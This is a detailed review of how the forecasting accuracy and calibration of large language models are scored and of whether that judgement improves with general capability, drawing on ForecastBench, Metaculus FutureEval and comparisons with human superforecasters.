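# Does judgement improve as AI models become more capable, or does it need targeted training?

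## What counts as good judgement, and how it is scored

Researchers on forecasting use "judgement" to mean the ability to estimate what is likely, to know how sure to be, and to advise well on decisions. Psychologists and meteorologists have long measured it in people, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in large language models, the systems trained to predict text behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give a model a question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March?" and the model answers with a probability, which they can score once March is over.

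Language models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, but it is less clear whether their judgement improves along with their other abilities or needs its own training. The answer would help a ministry that wants better forecasts of food prices decide whether to wait a few months for a stronger model or work on the one it has. It could train its current model on forecasting questions or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that runs searches, repeated forecasts and checks without changing the model.

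Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast real events, roughly compares the gains from scaffolds with those from newer models in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). In its fall 2025 tournament for forecasting programs, the five best programs with scaffolds beat the plain model by 5 to 11 points per question. The points are peer scores, which measure how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same questions. New models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added about as much as nine months of model progress. That figure probably overstates the benefit of scaffolds, because it includes only the five best programs and leaves out the scaffolds that failed.

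In earlier seasons, the choice of model mattered most, and simple programs built on the best models reached the top five. By that fall, 34 of 39 surveyed developers were using a leading model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that scaffolding now made a much larger difference. This is partly because, once nearly all entrants use similar models, the choice of model can no longer explain much of the difference in their results.

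### Three abilities under one word

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. It can only be judged over a set of forecasts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that it is separate from accuracy. A model that answers every question with 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. They also distinguish three signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to words as it writes, the number it states, and its hedging. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so a finding about word probabilities may not hold for stated numbers.

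Forecasting accuracy is how close the forecast probabilities are to what happened. It depends on calibration and also on resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

Good advice on a decision depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. A 10% chance of a dam failing is reason enough to evacuate the valley below, though the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. A good forecaster can therefore still be a poor adviser. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite the M6 forecasting competition as evidence that predictive skill is different from the ability to make profitable decisions.

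### Scores for probabilities

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some papers add up the squared gaps over every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so Brier scores from different papers often cannot be compared directly.

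The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and the penalty is the plain gap, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating improves the score. With the squared gap, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

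A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. This property matters for training as well as evaluation, because a model trained on an improper score learns to misstate its probabilities.

The log score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and with the sign reversed, lower is better:

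Log score = −ln p if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that question is 0.90 and the log score is 3.0. At 1%, they are 0.98 and 4.6. At 0%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1 and the log score is infinite. One confident mistake can therefore outweigh many good forecasts under a log-based measure such as the peer score, but have little effect on a forecaster's average Brier score.

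Many questions ask for a number, such as next year's inflation. The forecaster then gives a whole distribution, and the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the stated probability that the result will be y or less, x is the actual result, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold y, the expression under the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be y or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3%. A forecast that spread its probability evenly between 2% and 4% has a CRPS of 0.17 percentage points. A forecast of exactly 2.5% has a CRPS of 0.5 percentage points, which is the size of its error. Gneiting and Raftery note that this lets one compare single-number forecasts with full distributions on the same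 scale.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, covers calibration alone. The researcher sorts forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities and averages the gaps between what the forecaster said and what happened:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |p̄ₖ − ōₖ|

Group k contains nₖ forecasts with an average stated probability of p̄ₖ, and the event happened in a share ōₖ of them. For questions with right and wrong answers, p̄ₖ is the model's average confidence and ōₖ is the share it answered correctly. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push it towards zero by stating its overall average accuracy every time, and that the result depends on how the researcher chooses the groups.

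### Why accuracy and calibration can part ways

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the two fit together in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His formula splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ (p̄ₖ − ōₖ)²

Resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (ōₖ − ō)²

Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here ō is the share of all forecast events that happened. Despite its name, the reliability term measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the share of events that happened varies between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The formula is exact when all forecasts in a group are the same, and approximate when a group combines nearby values.

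Suppose two forecasters predict the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives 30 of the events a 90% chance, and 24 of those happen. B gives the other 70 a 10% chance, and 6 of those happen.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.003 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.107 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
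| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.106 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.369 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.040 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Forecaster B is somewhat overconfident. Events B gave a 90% chance happened 80% of the time, and events B gave a 10% chance happened 8.6% of the time. But B's Brier score is about half of A's (lower is better), because B can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If A were last year's model and B its successor, one researcher could correctly report that calibration had got worse, and another that accuracy had improved.

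Recalibration, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities with a formula fitted to past errors, could turn B's 90% into 80% and B's 10% into 8.6%, lowering the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.103. No such formula can help A, because A's forecasts don't distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

Resolution does not depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that does not has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability. Reversing every forecast would make the record perfect. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) treats resolution as the information in a set of forecasts, and calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes. Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the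 Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that proper scores in general, not only the Brier score, split this way, and that a better-informed forecaster gains through the resolution term.

Accuracy and calibration might therefore scale differently. A larger model that has learned more about the world should be better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which is called resolution. Calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match the frequency of events, depends on how the model turns evidence into a probability. Later training can improve or worsen calibration without changing what the model knows.

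In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents on prediction markets, the language models had little reliability error, and their resolution was close to or above that of the market prices. Random guessing had a very large reliability error and almost no resolution.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) show that the total Brier score can mislead on its own. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus models about events from before and after the end of their training data. The models scored better on the later events (0.193 against 0.207), although they could not have read about them. Resolution was worse on those events, falling from 0.048 to 0.034. The total still improved because calibration was better, with reliability going from 0.023 to 0.012, and because the later questions had lower uncertainty (0.215 against 0.233).

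Because question sets differ like this, meteorologists often report a skill score, the share of a reference forecaster's error that a forecast removes. If the reference forecaster always predicts the overall frequency, B's skill is 1 − 0.106/0.210, or about 50%. For Opus, the same calculation gives about 11% on the earlier events and 10% on the later ones, so the apparent improvement disappears.

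How much B's greater accuracy helps a decision-maker depends on the cost of preparing. Suppose each of the 100 events does 100 units of damage unless someone prepares for it, and preparing costs 20. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability is above 20%. Someone who relies on A prepares every time and spends 2,000. Someone who relies on B spends 600 preparing 30 times and loses another 600 to 6 events they didn't prepare for, a total of 1,200. If preparing costs only 5, the threshold falls to 5%. Both forecasters' probabilities are always above that, so both clients always prepare, each spends 500, and B's greater accuracy saves nothing.

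Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish, show that a proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted average over decisions in which someone acts if the forecast probability exceeds a threshold. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, which suits someone who worries about rare disasters. A model can therefore improve on average across these decisions without improving on the one a particular user faces.

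### Missing evidence and misused evidence

The Murphy decomposition describes forecasts after the fact. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to search for evidence and forecast from it, instead splits errors by where they come from. It compares three probabilities: the best forecast anyone could make from all the evidence available on the day, the best forecast from the evidence the model found, and the forecast the model gave. The information gap is the loss between the first and the second, and the reporting gap is the loss between the second and the third.

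For example, a commuter might estimate each morning the chance that their train will be late. On one day in four, the railway posts a notice of engineering works. The train is late 90% of the time on those days and 10% of the time on other days, which makes it late on 30% of days overall. A commuter who never looks at the notices can do no better than to estimate 30% every morning. This commuter ignores them but says 50%, because last week's delays are fresh in memory.

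With the notices, the commuter's best possible Brier score is 0.09. Not looking at them adds 0.12, which is the information gap. Saying 50% when the known record supports 30% adds another 0.04, which is the reporting gap. The commuter's actual score is the sum, 0.25. Ye and colleagues prove that the two gaps add up this way, on average, for every strictly proper score, provided the outcome has not leaked into the evidence.

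A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have a reporting gap. For example, a second commuter might read the notice every morning, draw no conclusion from it, and say 30% regardless. This commuter is perfectly calibrated and has all the evidence, so the whole loss of 0.12 is a reporting gap. "Reporting" here covers everything that happens after the forecaster has the evidence, including weak reasoning.

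The distinction matters for the ministry's choice because better search can supply missing information but can't fix a model's misreading of what it finds. Researchers can estimate the effects of missing information and misreading separately by giving different models the same articles, or the same model different articles. When Ye and colleagues did this, most of the gain from their training was in reporting.

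### What "more capable" means

General capability is how well a model does across many tasks, and studies measure it in four ways that do not always agree.

The simplest measure of a model's capability is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. This works for open models released in several sizes, such as the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that Li and colleagues compared. But Anthropic does not publish the figure for Claude, and models of equal size can differ greatly in their data and training.

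Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, reflects both the model's size and how much text it learned from. Outsiders often have to estimate it.

Release dates are convenient for plotting trends because they are known for every public model. But a later model may beat an earlier one simply because it was trained on more recent news. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test, Daily Oracle, in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged.

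The fourth measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark results alone, without assumptions about compute or release date. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is about equally difficult but has a higher α.

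ECI is the closest of the four to what people mean by a more capable model, but it has limits that matter for judgement. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may score low despite being very good in their own field, and that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. *General capability*, an essay on such scales, objects that the distance between two ECI values depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ. The order of models is more reliable than the spacing between them, so a claim that forecasting gains slow down at higher ECI needs more care than a claim that higher-scoring models forecast better. Headline benchmark results also rarely cover calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases.

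### What each hypothesis predicts

The targeted interventions, by contrast, are specialised training data, scaffolds, and outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a model makes forecasts and receives a reward based on what happened.

If judgement comes with general capability, stronger models should forecast better even when all models get the same prompt and evidence. Two equally capable models should also forecast about equally well, whatever their training, and the benefit of a targeted intervention should shrink as the underlying model improves. On this last point, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) expects much work on better AI forecasting to be obsolete within a couple of years. It cites the "bitter lesson", an AI researchers' maxim that methods that use more computation eventually overtake methods that build in human knowledge.

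If judgement needs targeted training, equally capable models should differ widely in judgement depending on how their developers trained them. A small model with the right training should beat much larger ones without it, and calibration could stay flat or get worse while benchmark scores rise. Forethought also gives reasons to expect this. People who build technology usually get quick, clear feedback, while people who predict politics have to deal with messy evidence and political bias. For forecasts more than a year ahead, there is little or no record of outcomes to train on.

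Several results seem to favour targeted work. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, small Llama models overtook far larger models such as DeepSeek-v3. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with a better scaffold beat the full GPT-5.4 with a plain one on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) finds that combinations of weaker models can match or beat a stronger one.

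Such results show that an intervention helps a weaker model, but they leave open whether the stronger model would have gained as much from it and so kept its full advantage. To find out, a study has to vary both the model and the intervention. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this by running each of several models in each of six scaffolds, with the same questions and tools.

Both hypotheses can be partly true. General capability might bring most of the resolution, while calibration depends on how a developer handles the final stage of training. The ministry needs to find out how an intervention's benefit changes from one model to the next. If a scaffold lowers the Brier score of today's model by 0.03 and would do the same for its successor, the ministry should build it now and upgrade the model later. If the successor gains nothing from it, the scaffold is useful only until that model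 arrives.

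## Forecasting accuracy across models given the same prompt

The most direct way to check whether judgement improves with general capability is to ask many models the same questions in the same words and compare their scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval do this continuously, using questions about future events. On both, newer and more capable models tend to forecast better. It is harder to establish that greater capability is the reason, because successive models differ in many other ways.

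### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) tests models only on questions about the future, because they may have read the answer to any question about the past. Every two weeks, software draws a new set of questions from a bank of several thousand for the models to forecast. It updates their scores each night as results come in.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates with figures from public databases. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Another was whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher a year later. The prompt includes the latest value of whatever the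 question is about.

The other half are market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. One asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes market questions as the better test of human-like forecasting skill. Looking up past frequencies helps with dataset questions and suits language models, while market questions often concern one-off events.

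A model can forecast well on market questions and poorly on dataset questions, or the reverse. In Karger and colleagues' first results, five leading models received the same prompt and background figures. GPT-4o had the best Brier score of the five on market questions (0.069) and the worst on dataset questions (0.186). Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score on dataset questions (0.162) but the second worst on market questions (0.106). Their overall scores were close, at 0.128 and 0.134. A single scale of general capability cannot explain why the models ranked differently on the two types of question.

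Comparing models over time brings a further problem, because a model released this year answers different questions from one released two years ago. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For dataset questions it estimates difficulty with a statistical model of this form:

Brier score = forecaster's typical error + question's difficulty + chance

Suppose model A scores 0.15 in a spring round and model C scores 0.13 in an autumn round, so C looks better. Model B scored 0.16 in spring and 0.12 in autumn, which suggests that the autumn questions were easier by 0.04. A beat B by 0.01 in spring and C lost to B by 0.01 in autumn, so A is ahead of C by 0.02 after adjusting for difficulty. The reliability of this comparison depends on the models that took part in both rounds.

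The results go on two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models as their developers released them, with a standard prompt and no search, scaffold or extra training. The prompt omits the market's current probability. The tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement, and its prompts for market questions include that probability. On this leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price.

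### Trends on ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues tested 17 models and compared their Brier scores with two measures of general capability. The first was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its correlation with Brier score was −0.68 (p = 0.003), so higher-rated models tended to have smaller errors. The second measure, training compute, had a correlation of −0.67 (p = 0.046).

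An increase of 100 Arena points is associated with a Brier score about 0.030 lower, and a tenfold increase in compute with a score about 0.028 lower. The fitted lines explain 47% and 41% of the variation between models, respectively, so more than half is due to other factors, including chance. The compute result is particularly uncertain. Under the standard test, its correlation and p-value imply a sample of only about nine models. When the researchers extrapolated the line to estimate how much compute would match expert human forecasters, the top of their confidence interval was nearly 900 times the bottom.

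The scores behind these correlations also may not measure forecasting ability well. Many market questions were still open at the time, and the researchers scored forecasts on those by their distance from the latest crowd forecast. The best-scoring configurations had received a slightly earlier crowd forecast in their prompts. A model that repeated this earlier forecast would have scored well, whatever its own ability.

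By October 2025, there was enough data to estimate a trend. Bastani and colleagues report a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They estimate that the best models improve by about 0.016 points a year, roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's score.

That estimate comes from the tournament leaderboard, where models could see the market price, and several of them copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and they matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

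Copying the market price inflates models' scores and hides progress, because a weak model that copies it scores nearly as well as a strong one that does. Bastani and colleagues found that scores on market questions improved by 0.015 points a year when models could see the price, compared with 0.036 on the baseline leaderboard, where they could not. The baseline figure is better evidence that newer models are better forecasters, because each model had to produce its own estimate.

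*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses more recent data to measure how much seeing the market price improves forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. It now reports a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the adjusted Brier score. Epoch AI describes it as a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. As of August 2026, the baseline models' median score on market questions was 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it.

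Having the market price improved Brier scores by about 0.13 points, equivalent to between three and four years of progress at the baseline rate. The median of 51.5 is also low, meaning that a typical baseline run without help did hardly better on market questions than a forecaster who always says 50%. This median pools many models, so it measures the general level of accuracy and not the trend.

Comparing index values from different dates doesn't reveal the trend either. Dominus shows that the benchmark recalculates part of the index as questions accumulate. One group of human forecasters made all its forecasts in July 2024, yet its published index fell by 4.7 points over four months of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which would end the benchmark's cleanest comparison of unaided models.

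Newer headline results come from the tournament leaderboard and reflect scaffolds as well as models. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.117, with a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 run a year later, which scored 0.102. The gain of 0.015 fits the earlier trend almost exactly. But the Grok entry could search the web and run code, and xAI averaged eight of its forecasts for each question, so some of the gain may be due to those additions. Similar additions may also have helped the systems that, by July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish statistically from expert human forecasters.

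### Metaculus's in-house bots

In FutureEval, Metaculus runs simple forecasting bots that share a prompt and differ mainly in the model behind them. For each question, a bot usually receives a summary of current news from the search service AskNews. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event might or might not come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model forecasts five times, and the bot submits a combination of the five forecasts.

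The two projects therefore measure slightly different things. ForecastBench's baseline models have only their training and the few figures in the prompt, while FutureEval's bots also have recent news, so their scores depend more on how well a model uses evidence. FutureEval's questions, which people write or select, are also more varied. Some require a number or a choice among several options, whereas ForecastBench's questions have so far all been yes-or-no.

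Metaculus ranks models with a skill score based on differences in log score, and sets GPT-4o at zero. If an event happens, one bot's score against another is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that leading models' scores rise by about 0.9 points a month, which adds up to about 11 points a year. If an event happens, a bot that gave it a 67% chance scores about 11 points more than one that gave it 60%.

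Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks models released up to the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 19.5 points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1, while GPT-4o scored zero. GPT-5.1 came out a year and a half after GPT-4o, so the gain between those two models was about 0.9 points a month.

Over a single season, newer models beat older ones much less consistently. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) ranked 65 in-house bots on 297 scored questions from spring 2026. GPT-5.1 came first, with an average peer score of 11.3 against the other in-house bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 8.9, then GPT-5.1's successor, GPT-5.2, with 8.6 and OpenAI's o3 with 8.5. o3 had been the clear winner in the second quarter of 2025, and it still beat most of the models released since. Claude Opus 4.5, which leads the long-run leaderboard,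 did not make the top twelve.

Much of this is chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's average is 7.2 to 15.5, about 4 points either way. Leading models take four or five months to improve by that much. Narrowing the interval to 0.9 points either way, the amount they improve in one month, would take about 6,200 questions. One season of FutureEval is therefore enough to distinguish models released a year or more apart, but not to reliably rank two consecutive releases.

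Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant change since spring in how a team of the ten best bots compared with Metaculus's professional forecasters. The tournament is open to outside developers, who choose their own prompts and tools, so the latest season's result is about whole systems and does not add a clear trend for models given the same prompt.

### More reasoning from the same model

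Many recent models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. In the spring season, Wilson compared eight pairs of bots in which one used a standard version of a model and the other used a version with more reasoning. The bot with more reasoning won every time. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. Wilson notes that this overstates the evidence somewhat, because all the pairs answered the same questions, so one unusual set of events could have favoured every bot with more reasoning.

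The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. GPT-5.1 had the largest published gap, but it gained only about a third as much on Metaculus's long-run leaderboard.

| Model | Ranking | Standard effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Spring 2026 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spring 2026 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Spring 2026 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
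| GPT-5.1 | Long-run leaderboard | 13.7 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Long-run leaderboard | 12.0 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| o3 | Long-run leaderboard | 13.6 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | Long-run leaderboard | 13.7 | 13.6 | −0.1 |

The two rankings use different comparison groups, so only the gains are roughly comparable. GPT-5, which was not among the eight pairs, gained nothing from extra effort. The rest typically gained two or three points, about the same as two or three months of model progress.

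This is the strongest evidence from either project that general reasoning ability helps with forecasting. When the two bots in a pair run the same model, knowledge and training can't explain the difference between them. But the experiment varies how much computation a model uses to answer, and a larger or better-trained model may not have the same advantage. The experiment also doesn't show how the model learned to reason well about forecasts. Its developer may have trained it only on mathematics and programming, or on forecasting questions too.

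### Other explanations for the trend

Differences in accuracy between models could have several explanations other than judgement. The most obvious is that newer models have information about more recent events. The forecasting company FutureSearch raises this about its own tests, in which the models' training data end at dates from June 2025 to May 2026. It notes that Claude Opus 5 had better information about the news of spring 2026 than older models did. That could have helped it search for the right things, even if it had no information about the outcomes.

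To limit the problem, Metaculus counts only forecasts from the first year after a model's first forecast. This excludes badly outdated models, but newer models still have an advantage. Suppose a model loses 0.3 points for each month its knowledge ages, and two models differ only in that one has training data ten months fresher. The fresher model will score 3 points higher on the same questions. If Metaculus links a long series of models through such comparisons, the advantage accumulates. In this example, it would account for 0.3 of the 0.9 points gained each month.

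ForecastBench has the same problem on dataset questions. According to Dominus, its difficulty estimates exclude models whose training data ended more than a year earlier, but a model ten months out of date still counts. If the model linking two rounds has become worse by the later round, that round's questions look harder than they were, and newer models get too much credit. Using a reference forecast that stays current, such as one from a panel of people or a market price, would avoid this.

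Outdated training data probably does not explain most of the trend on FutureEval, because the bots there receive current news. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites evidence that retrieval reduces the loss from ageing training data but does not remove it. o3 also did well in spring 2026, a year after it had led the field. If fresh knowledge were decisive, o3 should have fallen well behind by then.

Post-training is harder to rule out. OpenAI changed much more than the amount of training between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. One of the main changes was training models to reason at length before answering. A graph of scores against release dates doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings has a similar weakness, because post-training also affects which answers people prefer.

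Some of that post-training may have been on forecasting itself. Developers have reasons to be interested in forecasting, and xAI and Google DeepMind have both entered systems on ForecastBench. These entries aren't evidence that a general-purpose model was specially trained to forecast, but developers rarely publish a full account of their training data, so outsiders can't rule it out. If it did happen, part of the improvement on the leaderboards that looks like a result of general capability would come from targeted training.

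Copying a market price is easier to deal with, because an organiser can leave the price out of the prompt. Subtracting the price's score afterwards does not work. *Beyond Brier* explains that the price has the same score on a given question whichever model is forecasting. If all the models answer the same questions, subtracting that score changes every model's total equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Bastani and colleagues point out that models with web search could find the relevant market themselves, so withholding the price may no longer be enough.

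A shared prompt may also suit some models better than others, as Wilson acknowledges for the spring results, but other Metaculus research suggests that prompts matter less for stronger models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) adds that better prompts alone could not raise a weaker model to the level of the leading ones. Prompt fit could change the order of models with similar scores, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 or 15 points.

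At least one feature of FutureEval, however, makes weak models look better. Its software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range. Wilson notes that such forecasts come especially from bots with lower-quality models, which are therefore not penalised for their worst answers. The true gap between weak and strong models may be wider than the gap in their scores.

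Most of these explanations make little difference to a ministry choosing between two existing models, which can use the better forecaster even if its advantage comes only from fresher knowledge. They matter when the ministry is predicting how good next year's model will be. Gains from general capability should continue as long as capability rises, whereas gains from training specifically on forecasts depend on whether developers keep doing it. The ministry could perhaps get the gains from such training sooner by training its own model.

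### What a controlled test would need

To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train models of different sizes on the same data, with the same cutoff date, and give them the same post-training. Commercial releases almost never meet these conditions. Families of open models in several sizes come closer. One experiment, discussed later among the tasks on which stronger models do worse, varies size within the Llama family.

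The researchers would then give every model the same news articles, without market prices, and ask about future events. Using the same articles keeps the information gap the same for every model. They should also report calibration and resolution separately, because the leaderboards' single overall scores can't show which of the two has improved.

A second experiment could hold size fixed and vary the training cutoff date to measure how much newer knowledge improves forecasting accuracy. A third could compare one model before and after post-training. The three results together would let researchers estimate how much of the improvement of 0.9 points a month comes from each source. Only the developers have the models needed for all three experiments, and each comparison would need thousands of questions to detect differences as small as a month or two of progress.

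## Live tournaments between AI systems and expert forecasters

A ministry that wants forecasts would use a complete system, meaning a model and its scaffold, rather than a bare model with a fixed prompt. It would want to know whether that system forecasts as well as the experts it could hire instead. Live tournaments test this directly by having systems and people forecast the same kinds of future events. By late 2026, the organisers of the two main comparisons could no longer find a reliable difference in performance between the best systems and the best people. It is harder to determine how much of the systems' performance comes from their models and how much from their scaffolds.

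### The July 2026 result on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best system on the institute's tournament leaderboard came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and filters out anything irrelevant or stale. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

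For each system, the Institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value is the chance that the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin if that hypothesis were true. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the Institute calls all four systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

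That does not show that the AI systems forecast as well as the superforecasters. A p-value of 0.14 means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven between equally good forecasters. Such a gap would also be unsurprising if the superforecasters were slightly better. The evidence for parity is strongest for Cassi, because there was almost no gap between it and the superforecasters.

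By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics. By July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions alone. Cassi's system and one anonymous entry also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the overall scores that autumn on ForecastBench's Brier Index, where higher is better. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not. The experts are therefore far from perfect, and AI systems have room to outperform them.

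### The age of the human forecasts

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed the claim within days. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The objection is sound despite that interest, and the Institute had listed the same problem first among its own caveats.

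The 39 superforecasters in that exercise forecast only once. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison depends on ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty. The difficulty of a market question is measured by the market's own error, so the comparison is fair only if market prices were as hard to improve on in 2026 as in July 2024. If markets have become more accurate since then, the adjustment understates how good the newer systems are, and it overstates this if markets have become less accurate.

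Dominus checked whether the mix of questions had distorted the result. Forecasters tend to do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could make a group look better than it is. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool only changed their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179 Brier points, so the mix is not a serious problem. However, the human score on market questions is based on only 57 questions.

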